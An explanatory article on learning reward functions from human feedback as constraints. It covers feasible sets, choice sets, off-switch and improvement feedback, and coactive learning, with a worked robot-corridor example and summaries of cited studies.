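# Learning rewards by constraints: how human feedback narrows the set of possible reward functions

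## Reward functions and the set of rewards that fit the feedback

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning and robotics that tries to infer what a machine should aim for from what people do. A *reward function* represents this aim by giving each possible behaviour a score, and the machine looks for the behaviour that scores highest. People can write the function themselves, but they also give evidence about it when they demonstrate a task, choose between two behaviours, or alter a behaviour they dislike. In constraint-based reward learning, each piece of feedback rules out the reward functions that conflict with it, and the machine keeps all the others instead of immediately choosing a best guess.

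Researchers learn rewards indirectly because writing them by hand is harder than it looks. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its example. A driver weighs speed against following distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. A reward function has to put a number on each of these. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward for driving well. They reported that, in practice, engineers often adjust the numbers by hand until the machine behaves as they want.

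### Scoring a trajectory

A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run of a task, for instance every position of a robot from its start to its goal. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, define a reward function as a map from trajectories to numbers, so that r(ξ) is the score of the trajectory ξ. No one could list a separate score for every trajectory of a realistic task. Researchers therefore commonly describe a trajectory by a few *features*, which are measured properties such as speed or the distance kept from a person, and assume that the reward is linear in them:

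r(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ)

Here the φ's are the features and the w's are the *weights*, which set how much each feature counts. The assumption makes learning a reward much simpler, because it now means learning n numbers. But two trajectories with the same features get the same score whatever the weights, and a property missing from the list adds nothing to the score, however much people care about it.

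In this example, a robot has to pass a person in a corridor. Its trajectories have two features, speed and clearance (the distance it keeps from the person), both in arbitrary units. It has four trajectories to choose from. A is fast with no clearance, C is very slow with a large clearance, and B and D lie in between, with D nearly as fast as A. The weights on speed and clearance are (cos t, sin t) for some angle t between 0 and 90 degrees, so only speed counts at 0 degrees and only clearance counts at 90. The true reward, which matches what the person wants, has t = 45 degrees, so the two features count equally, but the robot is not given this angle.

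| Trajectory | Speed | Clearance | True score (t = 45°) | Angles at which it scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | 0° to 18.4° |
| D | 3.7 | 0.9 | 3.25 | 18.4° to 32.5° |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3.54 | 32.5° to 63.4° |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2.83 | 63.4° to 90° |

Each trajectory's true score is the sum of its features after multiplying each by 0.707, which is both the cosine and the sine of 45 degrees. B has the highest score. The last column is calculated from the angles at which neighbouring trajectories tie. For example, D and B tie when 3.7 cos t + 0.9 sin t = 3 cos t + 2 sin t, which gives tan t = 0.7/1.1, or t of about 32.5 degrees.

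The available trajectories depend on the *environment*, the layout and dynamics in which the machine acts. Widening a corridor or moving a person would change the available trajectories but not the reward. Abbeel and Ng thought this was a good reason to learn rewards. Copying a driver's exact path is useless when the traffic differs every time, but a description of what the driver cares about can be used on other roads.

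The usual measure of the harm done by a wrong reward is *regret*, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. If ξ* is the best trajectory under the true reward r*, and ξ̂ is the best trajectory under the learned reward, the regret is r*(ξ*) − r*(ξ̂). Jeon and colleagues computed its average and worst case in *test environments*, where no one had given any feedback. In the corridor, a robot that estimated t at 25 degrees would choose D and earn 3.25 instead of 3.54, a regret of about 0.28 when computed from the unrounded rewards. One that estimated t at 10 degrees would choose A and lose 0.71. A robot that estimated t at 60 degrees would lose nothing, because it would still choose B even though its weights were 15 degrees off. Regret depends on what the robot does, so a sizeable error in the weights can cause no regret in one environment but some in another.

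### Why only the direction of the weights matters

Multiplying both weights by ten multiplies every score in the corridor by ten, so B still ranks first, D still ranks second, and the robot behaves as before. The same holds for any positive multiplier and any number of features, so we can't learn the length of the weight vector from how someone ranks trajectories. Researchers call this *scale ambiguity* and deal with it by fixing the length. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) places the weights on a sphere of radius one, which leaves n − 1 numbers to learn instead of n. With two features the sphere is a circle and a single angle is enough, which is why the corridor example has t as its only unknown.

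The multiplier has to be positive, since a negative one would reverse the ranking of trajectories. Restricting t to the range from 0 to 90 degrees, unlike choosing a scale, assumes that people never want the robot slower or closer for its own sake. This seems safe enough in the corridor, but if it were false, no feedback could correct it, because the right weights would have been excluded from the start.

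The length of the weight vector does affect the regret. If the weights were ten times as long, the regret from choosing A in the corridor would be 7.1 instead of 0.71, even though the robot did the same thing. A regret figure therefore means little unless everyone uses the same scale. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) fix the scale for this reason in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Their method takes as input how far each human demonstrator may fall short of the best possible behaviour, and a shortfall of 0.1 is a definite amount only if the scale of the rewards is fixed.

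### The feasible set and the point estimate

The *feasible set* is the set of all reward functions consistent with the feedback received so far. For the corridor robot, it starts as the whole range of angles from 0 to 90 degrees. A *constraint* is an inequality that feedback places on the reward. If the reward is linear, each constraint keeps only the weights on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and the feasible set contains the weights that satisfy every constraint. A *point estimate* is a single reward function chosen to represent everything the machine has learned, such as t = 40 degrees. The feasible set is cruder than a Bayesian approach, which gives each reward a probability, because a reward is either in the set or out of it.

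*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) formally defines the feasible set, the set of rewards that fit an expert's demonstrations. A reward belongs to this set if the expert's *policy*, a rule for choosing actions in each state, earns as much under it as the best possible policy would. Infinitely many rewards meet this condition, however many demonstrations the expert provides, and all are equally plausible candidates for the expert's real aim. For an expert who makes mistakes, the definition requires only that the shortfall from the best policy lie within a known range.

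Each new constraint can only remove rewards, so the set never grows. Kim and colleagues apply this to several imperfect demonstrators. They form one set for each demonstrator, containing the rewards under which that person's behaviour is close enough to optimal, and keep only the rewards that lie in every set. Adding a demonstrator can leave this final set unchanged, but they prove that the set shrinks if, roughly, the new demonstrator is close enough to optimal and visits enough situations that no earlier demonstrator visited.

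Lazzati and colleagues prove that when a task has very many states, a learner cannot efficiently estimate the feasible set from an expert's demonstrations without further assumptions, even if the rewards and the dynamics are linear in known features. Instead of testing whether or not a reward is in the set, they propose measuring its degree of compatibility, which is higher the closer the expert's policy comes to the best one for that reward. Their result applies to learners that have to estimate a whole policy from samples. A comparison of two trajectories is easier to use, since the machine can compute the features of both and write down the inequality exactly.

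### From one expert to many kinds of feedback

The inequalities go back to Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning takes its name from the ordinary problem turned round: instead of finding good behaviour for a given reward, it looks for a reward that explains given behaviour. Ng and Russell described the complete set of rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. In the simplest version each state has its own reward, and V lists the value of every state, meaning the total reward an agent can expect from there on if it follows the expert, with later rewards counting for less. Let p* be the probabilities of the next state after the expert's action, and pₐ the probabilities after some other action a. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when

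(p* − pₐ) · V ≥ 0

for every state and every alternative action. Put in words, no single departure from the expert's choice leads, on average, to a better place. V is a linear function of the rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality on them.

A reward of zero in every state satisfies all these constraints. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) point out in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this reward makes every other policy optimal too, so it is of no practical use. The same is true of any reward that is equal in all states, because every action then leads to equally good states and the left-hand side is always zero. The constraints allow such rewards because "≥" permits ties between the expert's behaviour and the alternatives. Ng and Russell called the existence of so many fitting rewards *degeneracy* and treated it as a key issue.

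Fixing the length of the weights only partly helps. It excludes the weights (0, 0), which is enough in the corridor because no other weights give all four trajectories the same score. But if all four had the same clearance, the weights (0, 1) would give them the same score, and fixing the length would not exclude those weights. Kim and colleagues have the same problem. They require the rewards to add up to one, but the reward that is equal everywhere still satisfies every constraint.

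Among the rewards that satisfied the inequalities, Ng and Russell looked for one that separated the expert's action from the next best as widely as possible, with a preference for small and simple rewards. As Komanduru and Honorio observe, Ng and Russell did this to obtain a unique answer, which the expert's behaviour did not determine.

Maximum-margin methods developed the same idea. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeatedly picks the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that the algorithm might never recover the expert's true reward. But they showed that if a policy's feature totals differ from the expert's by at most ε, its total reward under any weights of length one or less also differs by at most ε. The learner can therefore do nearly as well as the expert without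 knowing the true reward, as long as it stays in the environment where the expert performed.

According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), Ratliff and colleagues proposed maximum margin planning in 2006 to obtain a unique solution. By then, the inequalities were being used to estimate a single reward function. Their method requires a wider margin over behaviour that differs more from the expert's. It also allows some violations of the inequalities, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as an advantage when the expert is imperfect.

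Jeon and colleagues widened the range of evidence beyond the familiar demonstrations and comparisons. A person also reveals something about the reward by pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off. Jeon and colleagues treated all of these as choices from a set of options, which may be implicit, and showed that if the person always picks the best option, each choice becomes a set of inequalities on the reward. Different kinds of feedback can therefore narrow the same feasible set. In 2021 Metelli and colleagues made the set itself the object of study in inverse reinforcement learning, and Lazzati and colleagues credit them with introducing the term "feasible reward set".

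### Constraints on the reward and constraints on behaviour

The word "constraint" has a different meaning in the neighbouring field of *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, where a machine learns a limit on what it may do, such as a minimum distance between cars merging on a highway, and usually knows the reward already. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes a recent method in which the learner can observe the task's rewards but has to infer the limits from demonstrations of safe behaviour. Demonstrations can be ambiguous here too, since several different forbidden zones can explain the same detour.

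The two kinds of learning can produce the same behaviour in one setting and different behaviour in another. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two routes to a goal. The shorter route passes through a certain spot and earns 10. The longer route avoids the spot and earns 9, and the expert always takes it. One learner infers that the spot is forbidden. Another infers that it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5, which reduces the shorter route's reward to 8.5. Both learners therefore take the longer route, as the expert does. If the longer route's reward then falls to 8, the first learner still avoids the spot, but the second goes through it because 8.5 is more than 8.

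A learned reward always allows this kind of trade. In the corridor, a rule that clearance must never fall below 1 would forbid A and D at any speed. Under the true reward, which has no such rule, the robot should pass the person with no clearance if doing so allows a speed above 5. Preventing this requires a limit on behaviour or a reward that is not linear in clearance, and feedback about t cannot supply either.

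## How a piece of feedback becomes an inequality

What feedback reveals about the reward depends on what else the person could have done. Someone who asks the corridor robot for trajectory D when the only alternative is A wants more clearance than A gives. If B was also available, choosing D also means that B's extra clearance isn't worth its slower speed to them. Jeon and colleagues' model, *reward-rational choice*, therefore treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Using the model requires knowing the options, which trajectory each one stands for, and how reliably people choose the better one.

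### Options and the trajectories they stand for

The *choice set*, written C, contains the options the robot assumes the person chose from. A comparison makes this set explicit by showing the person both trajectories. When the person gives a demonstration, the set is implicit, and the robot assumes they could have demonstrated any possible trajectory.

A reward function scores only trajectories, and many options are not trajectories. Pressing an off-switch, for example, has no speed or clearance. The model therefore includes a *grounding* ψ, a function that maps each option to a trajectory. In a comparison or a demonstration, the options are already trajectories. Pressing the off-switch at time t maps to what the robot did up to t, followed by standing still until the end of the run. Leaving the switch alone maps to the trajectory the robot was going to complete.

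Some options fit several trajectories. "Do not go into the water" fits every dry route, so Jeon and colleagues treat it as an equal chance of taking each one and score it by the routes' average reward. What the person chose not to say also matters. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction too, but a person who wanted that would have said "Stay still" instead.

### From a probability to a constraint

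People do not always choose the best option. The model assumes that they are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward. If each option stands for one trajectory, the probability of choosing c* is

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

where the sum runs over every option c in C. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. Suppose the corridor robot asks the person to compare B with D, whose true scores differ by 0.28. The person picks B with probability 0.57 if β is 1, and 0.94 if β is 10. Making the weights ten times as long would have the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so a value of β, like a regret figure, means little until the scale of the reward is fixed.

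To learn from the answer, the robot applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each reward by the probability of the observed choice under that reward, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. With β at 1, the choice of B has probability 0.57 if t is 45 degrees and 0.43 if t is 20 degrees, so the answer is only weak evidence for 45. With β at 10, these probabilities are 0.94 and 0.06, so the answer leaves little probability on 20 degrees.

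A constraint is the limit of this process. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(β r(ψ(c*))) gives

P(c* | r, C) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−β [r(ψ(c*)) − r(ψ(c))]))

where the sum now leaves out c* itself. Let β grow without limit. If c* scores higher than every other option, each exponential shrinks to zero and the probability tends to 1. If even one other option scores higher than c*, its exponential grows without limit and the probability tends to 0. If c* ties for the best score with one other option, the probability tends to a half. The rewards that could still have led to the choice are therefore those that satisfy

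r(ψ(c*)) ≥ r(ψ(c)) for every c in C

In words, the chosen option scores at least as high as every other option.

A learner can also satisfy the constraints with a finite β. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) fits a reward by minimising a loss based on the negative logarithm of the probability of all the feedback. If the fitted reward reversed even one stated preference, that preference would have a probability below a half, which alone would push the loss above log 2 (about 0.69). A loss below log 2 therefore guarantees that the reward agrees with every preference.

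Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula for these probabilities from the idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for something good enough. Suppose a person falls short of the best available reward by some average amount. Many patterns of choice would produce that average, and the Boltzmann formula gives the one that requires no further assumptions (the one with maximum entropy). Each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β, and β grows without limit as the shortfall goes to zero. Researchers rarely measure β. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods treat it as a fixed number that represents the overall noisiness of the feedback.

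*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the formula from axioms instead. The main axiom is that the relative preference between two options should not depend on what else is available. Pitis offers this as a rule for artificial agents, not as a description of people, and notes that it fails when options are similar. For example, adding a copy of D to the choice between B and D lowers the probability of B from 0.57 to 0.40 at β = 1. But a person who sees no difference between the copies has no reason to choose B less often. The constraint avoids this problem because the copy only repeats an existing inequality.

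### The inequalities for five kinds of feedback

In the table, ξ_R is the robot's own trajectory, and ξ_stopped is the same trajectory until the off-switch is pressed, after which the robot stands still.

| Feedback | Choice set | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: the person prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ | The two trajectories | r(ξ₁) ≥ r(ξ₂) |
| Improvement: the person alters ξ_R into ξ_improved | The original and the altered trajectory | r(ξ_improved) ≥ r(ξ_R) |
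| Demonstration of ξ_D | Every possible trajectory | r(ξ_D) ≥ r(ξ) for every ξ |
| Off-switch | Press it or do nothing | r(ξ_stopped) ≥ r(ξ_R) |
| Reward | Reward or punish | r(ξ_R) ≥ r(ξ_expected) |
| Punishment | Reward or punish | r(ξ_expected) ≥ r(ξ_R) |

An improvement has the same form as a comparison, except that the person makes one of the two trajectories. Some methods treat the improved trajectory as a demonstration, which is a much stronger assumption.

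The off-switch inequality comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, a robot can propose an action and wait, and the person either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off. Being off is worth zero, so a rational person presses the switch only if the action is worth less than zero. If the person doesn't press it, the inequality reverses. Both inferences require the person to know what the robot was about to do. The robot in the game announces its action, but a person in a corridor may press the switch because they wrongly expect a collision. The paper also gives the example of a toddler alone in a self-driving car. The car could learn very little from the toddler's use of the switch.

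People give reward and punishment relative to what they expect, rather than as absolute scores. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. The dog behaved badly, passably or well in its first two runs, depending on the group. In the third run, every group saw it take the same passable route, which was safe but not the shortest. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average feedback for the first step of that route was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −10.8 after good behaviour and −18.3 after passable behaviour.

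Jeon and colleagues therefore compare the robot's trajectory with ξ_expected, the trajectory the person expected. But it isn't obvious which trajectory this is. The dogs that had been passable all along repeated their earlier behavior exactly, and people still punished them, perhaps because people expected progress. The robot has to guess, and a wrong guess can turn a lower bound on t into an upper bound. If a person who expected B punishes D, the correct inequality is r(B) ≥ r(D), which requires t to be at least 32.5 degrees. If the robot assumes the person expected A, it will infer r(A) ≥ r(D), which requires t to be at most 18.4 degrees and rules out the true reward.

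*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) treats a numerical rating as an equality, with r(ξ) equal to the rating, rather than as an inequality between trajectories. This is a far stronger assumption, since a person's "seven out of ten" has to be on the same scale as the reward.

### Half-spaces and cones

If the reward is linear, each inequality has a simple shape. Let Δφ be the features of the preferred trajectory minus those of the other one. Then r(ξ₁) ≥ r(ξ₂) becomes

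w · Δφ ≥ 0

Suppose the person in the corridor prefers B, with features (3, 2), to A, with features (4, 0). Then Δφ is (−1, 2), and the inequality is −cos t + 2 sin t ≥ 0, or t ≥ 26.6 degrees. The weights that satisfy it lie on one side of a line through the origin, at right angles to Δφ. With three features the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane. It always passes through the origin because zero weights give both trajectories the same reward. The allowed side is a *half-space*, which contains half of all possible weights, but the inequality does not necessarily halve the feasible set. Here it removes 26.6 of the 90 degrees.

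An instruction also gives a half-space, because the average reward of several trajectories is the reward of their average features. Suppose "keep your distance" means B or C with equal probability, and the alternative instruction, "hurry", means A or D with equal probability. Their average features are (2, 2.5) and (3.85, 0.45), respectively. If a person says "keep your distance", t must therefore be at least 42.1 degrees.

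A demonstration of B gives three inequalities, because B must score at least as high as each of A, C and D. The comparison with A requires t ≥ 26.6 degrees, the one with D requires t ≥ 32.5 degrees, and the one with C requires t ≤ 63.4 degrees. The inequality from D makes the one from A redundant, so the feasible set runs from 32.5 to 63.4 degrees, which is exactly the range where B scores highest.

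The weights that satisfy several inequalities form a *convex cone*. It is a cone because lengthening or shortening a weight vector does not change the sign of w · Δφ. It is convex because, if w and v both satisfy an inequality, so does any mixture aw + bv with a and b not negative:

(aw + bv) · Δφ = a(w · Δφ) + b(v · Δφ) ≥ 0

The feasible set therefore has no holes or separate pieces. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* projects the cone onto the sphere of weight vectors of length one, where it covers a patch that each new preference can shrink. In the corridor, this patch is an arc of a circle. Kim and colleagues find a cone for whole policies in the same way.

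Each new piece of feedback intersects the cone with one or more half-spaces, so the cone never grows, and the order of the feedback doesn't matter. Once an inequality removes a reward, that reward cannot return, no matter how strongly later feedback supports it. With a finite β, a reward that becomes improbable after one answer can become probable again after others.

### When the true reward is sure to survive

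The true reward stays in the feasible set if it satisfies every inequality. Three premises guarantee this. The true reward must belong to the family the robot considers, such as rewards linear in speed and clearance. The robot must be right about the choice set, including which trajectory each option stands for. And the person must have chosen the best option. If any premise fails, the guarantee is lost, so a missing feature or a mistaken choice set can exclude the true reward even when the person makes no error. Lazzati and colleagues' claim that the feasible set contains the expert's true reward rests on their assumption that the expert is optimal, or suboptimal within known limits.

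Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person chose from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

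Freedman and colleagues measured the damage by simulating people who demonstrated routes across four grids containing lava. Each person chose the best route from their own set, but the robot assumed they had chosen from a different set. The regret in the table is how much true reward the robot lost compared with one that assumed the right set. Negative regret means the mistake helped. "Best option" means the best in either set.

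| Robot's assumed set | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger than the person's | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger than the person's | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The mistakes were harmless on average when the person could choose the best option. Freedman and colleagues explain this for the first two rows with a proof. If the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the two sets turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. The expected regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely, though a single mistake can still do harm. The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not affect the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases of very high regret, the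 worst being 24.7.

Those disasters can happen because the person's choice may be the worst option in the set the robot assumes they had. The robot then learns the opposite of what the person wants. This cannot happen when the assumed set contains every option the person actually had, provided they had a real choice, because the chosen option is then better than at least one other.

The same division matters even more for constraints. If the person could choose the best option and did, every inequality is true and the true reward survives. If the robot's set contains something better that the person could not choose, one inequality is false and removes the true reward. Suppose the person in the corridor demonstrates with a joystick that cannot go slower than 3.5. They can show only A or D, and they choose D:

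- A robot that knows this infers t ≥ 18.4 degrees, which keeps the true reward.
- A robot that assumes all four trajectories were possible infers a range from 18.4 to 32.5 degrees. If it acts on the middle of the range, it chooses D, with a regret of 0.28.
- A robot that assumes the choice was between D and B infers t ≤ 32.5 degrees. The middle of that range leads it to choose A, with a regret of 0.71.

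Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger choice set when in doubt, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. This advice suits their robot, which used the Boltzmann formula and so never ruled a reward out completely. It is riskier for a robot that uses constraints, because every extra option adds an inequality that might be false. To keep the true reward, it is safer to include only options that the person certainly had. The experiment also gives only limited evidence of how often such mistakes occur, since it mostly drew the choice sets at random, which the researchers call unrealistic. They did test one plausible bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot inferred that the person had rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and the regret was 0.666.

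Using only explicit choice sets would avoid the problem, but it would lose most of the information in a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues argue that an implicit set lets the robot benefit from a person's search through options that nobody could list. In the corridor, the demonstration of B leaves a range of 30.9 degrees, while the comparison of B with A leaves 63.4. The difference comes entirely from C and D, which the person never mentioned. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, found the same advantage in a simulated grid. After five pieces of feedback of one kind, demonstrations left the smallest feasible set and emergency stops the largest, because one demonstration gives many inequalities and a comparison, correction or stop gives only one. However, their simulated teacher never makes mistakes and the learner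 has the right choice set, so the experiment measures the benefit of an implicit set but not its risk.

Comparing a demonstration with every possible behaviour is often impractical. Brown and colleagues object that there may be infinitely many, and they compare demonstrations only with trajectories that the learning agent produced. This is safe only until the agent becomes better than the demonstrator. Metz and colleagues compare demonstrations with random behaviour, which worked better in their experiments than using other imperfect trajectories. A demonstration almost always beats random behaviour, so these inequalities are rarely false, but they rule out fewer reward functions.

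## Improvement feedback

Someone who alters a robot's trajectory is saying that the new version is better than the old one, not that it is the best available. They may have stopped because further changes were too much trouble, or because they couldn't think of anything better. If the robot assumes the new trajectory is the best available, it can rule out the true reward even when the person has made no mistake.

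### Better, but not necessarily best

Suppose the corridor robot shows A, its fastest trajectory, and the person changes it to D, giving up 0.3 of speed for 0.9 of clearance. If the robot reads this as an improvement, it concludes only that D scores at least as high as A:

−0.3 cos t + 0.9 sin t ≥ 0

This holds when tan t is at least 1/3. The feasible set now runs from 18.4 to 90 degrees and still contains the true reward at 45 degrees.

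If the robot treats D as a demonstration, D must also score at least as high as B and C. As in the joystick example, the feasible set then runs only from 18.4 to 32.5 degrees. It is 14 degrees wide instead of nearly 72, but it excludes the true reward. The inequality against B is false because this person prefers B to D but did not get as far as B.

Treating an improvement as a demonstration causes more trouble when someone improves a trajectory in steps. Suppose the robot later shows D and the person changes it to B. As improvements, the two changes require t to be at least 18.4 and at least 32.5 degrees, which is consistent. As demonstrations, the first requires t to be at most 32.5 degrees and the second at least 32.5, which leaves only the angle at which D and B tie, even though the person wanted the same thing throughout.

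Reading the change as an improvement also has a drawback, because it bounds t on only one side. The change from A to D does not show how much clearance would be too much, so 90 degrees stays in the feasible set, and at 90 degrees the robot would crawl past the person on trajectory C. An upper bound requires someone to correct a trajectory that is too cautious. Changing C to B, for example, would require t to be at most 63.4 degrees.

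### Coactive learning

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) develops a theory of learning from improvements alone. In each round, the learner offers the option it currently scores highest, and the person returns something better if they can. In web search, one of the paper's main examples, someone who clicks the second and fourth results would probably have preferred those two at the top, but that reordered list is unlikely to be the best possible one.

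The theory needs some measure of how good the improvements are. Feedback is *α-informative* if it closes at least a fraction α of the gap between what the learner offered and the best available option, apart from some slack s:

r(ξ_improved) − r(ξ_R) ≥ α [r(ξ*) − r(ξ_R)] − s

As before, ξ_R is the robot's own trajectory and ξ* is the best one under the true reward. The fraction α is above 0 and at most 1, and the slack s is the amount by which the feedback's improvement falls short of α times the largest possible improvement. In the corridor, changing A to D raises the true score by 0.42 out of a possible 0.71, so with no slack α is about 0.6. A perfect demonstration has α = 1.

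Their basic algorithm, the *preference perceptron*, keeps a single weight vector that starts at zero. After each improvement it adds the difference in features:

w_new = w_old + φ(ξ_improved) − φ(ξ_R)

The learner raises the weights of features that the person increased and lowers the weights of those the person reduced. It does not need the value of α, which appears only in the analysis.

The table shows how the algorithm runs in the corridor. We assume that the robot shows A when all trajectories tie at the start, and that the person always changes A to D and changes C or D to B.

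| Round | Weights on speed and clearance | Robot shows | Person changes it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | A | D |
| 2 | (−0.3, 0.9) | C | B |
| 3 | (1.7, −0.1) | A | D |
| 4 | (1.4, 0.8) | D | B |
| 5 | (0.7, 1.9) | C | B |
| 6 | (2.7, 0.9) | A, tied with D | D |
| 7 | (2.4, 1.8) | B | No change |

From the seventh round on, the robot shows B, so the person has nothing to correct and the weights stop changing. The robot has learned what to do in this corridor, but it hasn't learned the true reward, because its weights correspond to an angle of 36.9 degrees instead of 45.

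In the third round, the robot goes back to A, which the person has already rejected, because the correction to C cancelled what the robot had learned from the correction to A. A robot that kept every constraint could not return to A. After the first two corrections, its feasible set would run from 18.4 to 63.4 degrees, and the middle of that range gives B. But the perceptron has an advantage when people make mistakes, since later corrections can outweigh a bad one.

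### What the regret bound promises

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after T rounds

average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (s₁ + … + s_T) / (αT)

R is an upper limit on the length of any feature vector, and ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weight vector. Together they set the scale of the rewards. The first term shrinks with more rounds, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. A smaller α makes it larger, because the learner learns less from smaller improvements. The second term is the average slack divided by α. It does not shrink with more rounds if people keep making mistakes at the same rate.

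The proof first bounds the length of the weight vector w. The learner always offers the option it scores highest, so the improved option scores no higher under the current weights. Each update therefore has a dot product of at most zero with the current w, which keeps the length of w to at most 2R√T after T rounds. Each update also raises w · w* by exactly the true improvement the person made. Since w · w* is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, the true improvements sum to at most 2R‖w*‖√T. Without slack, each improvement is at least α times the regret in that round, so dividing by αT gives the first term.

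In the corridor, R is 4, the true weights have length 1 and α is 0.6, so the bound is 13.3/√T. The worst possible regret there is 0.71, so the bound isn't useful until round 356. By then the robot in the table would have an average regret of about 0.01. The bound is very loose here, but it holds even if the learner faces a different situation in every round. Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Their worst case introduces a new feature in every round, so nothing the learner already knows helps.

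The bound limits regret in the situations that came up during learning, but not the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. A learner can therefore satisfy it and still have the wrong reward, as the corridor robot does at 36.9 degrees.

### How often an improvement is really an improvement

To check whether people's behaviour supplies valid improvements, Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 undergraduates who had each answered ten questions with Google. They built an improved ranking by moving every result the student clicked to the top of the original list, and five assessors judged how relevant the results were. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the clicks had not changed the order. The improvements remained accurate when the experimenters had made the original results worse, for instance by reversing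 the top ten.

This is good enough for the perceptron, but it would be a serious problem for a feasible set. Excluding ties, about one ranking in seven was worse than the original, and each of those would give a false inequality. If such errors were independent, ten improvements would all be correct only about a fifth of the time. These improvements came from clicks, though, and a person who deliberately corrects a robot may make fewer mistakes.

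Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, compared the perceptron with an update that comes closer to enforcing a constraint. This *passive-aggressive* update changes the weights just enough for the latest improvement to score higher than the original by a fixed margin. It performed worst in a simulated path-planning task. The researchers suggest that it changes the weights too much in response to each new piece of data, so any noise can do a lot of damage.

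They also relaxed the assumption that people can find large improvements. Their simulated expert makes small local changes, such as reconnecting two legs of a delivery route, and stops when no change is worth the effort. This expert cares about how many changes they have to make. One version of the perceptron multiplies each update by that number, so the learner adjusts more after solutions that needed many changes. With this version, the total number of changes during learning stays below a fixed limit if the expert makes no mistakes.

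### Teaching a robot with small corrections

Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, tried coactive learning on two robots with two arms each. A PR2 did 35 household tasks, such as pouring water or carrying a bowl past a laptop, and a Baxter did 16 grocery checkout tasks, such as moving eggs or a knife. People could improve a trajectory in three ways:

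- They could look through the robot's ranked list on a touch screen and pick a trajectory that was better than the top one.
- On the Baxter, they could take hold of the arm, which went light in their hands, and move it to a better position at one point on its path.
- On the PR2, whose hardware did not allow this, they could move a point on the path in a simulator.

To measure performance, the researchers had experts rate 3,400 trajectories from 1 to 5. The learning algorithm did not use these ratings. The scores below are the rating of the robot's top choice divided by the rating of the best trajectory, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback. The two learning methods started without prior training.

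| Method | Grocery checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Path planner with no preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Preferences that programmers wrote by hand | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Feedback read as optimal demonstrations | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Feedback read as improvements | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The last two rows come closest to a direct test of the two readings. When the robot treated every correction as the best possible trajectory, it did worse at the checkout than it did with the handwritten preferences. Jain and colleagues explain that it accumulated contradictory examples, as the corridor robot would if it took D and then B for demonstrations. The gap between the readings was widest in tasks near people, where the demonstration reading scored 0.33 at the checkout and 0.36 in the household, while the improvement reading scored 0.90 and 0.78. The gap was much smaller in household tasks that were mainly about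 handling an object, at 0.83 against 0.93.

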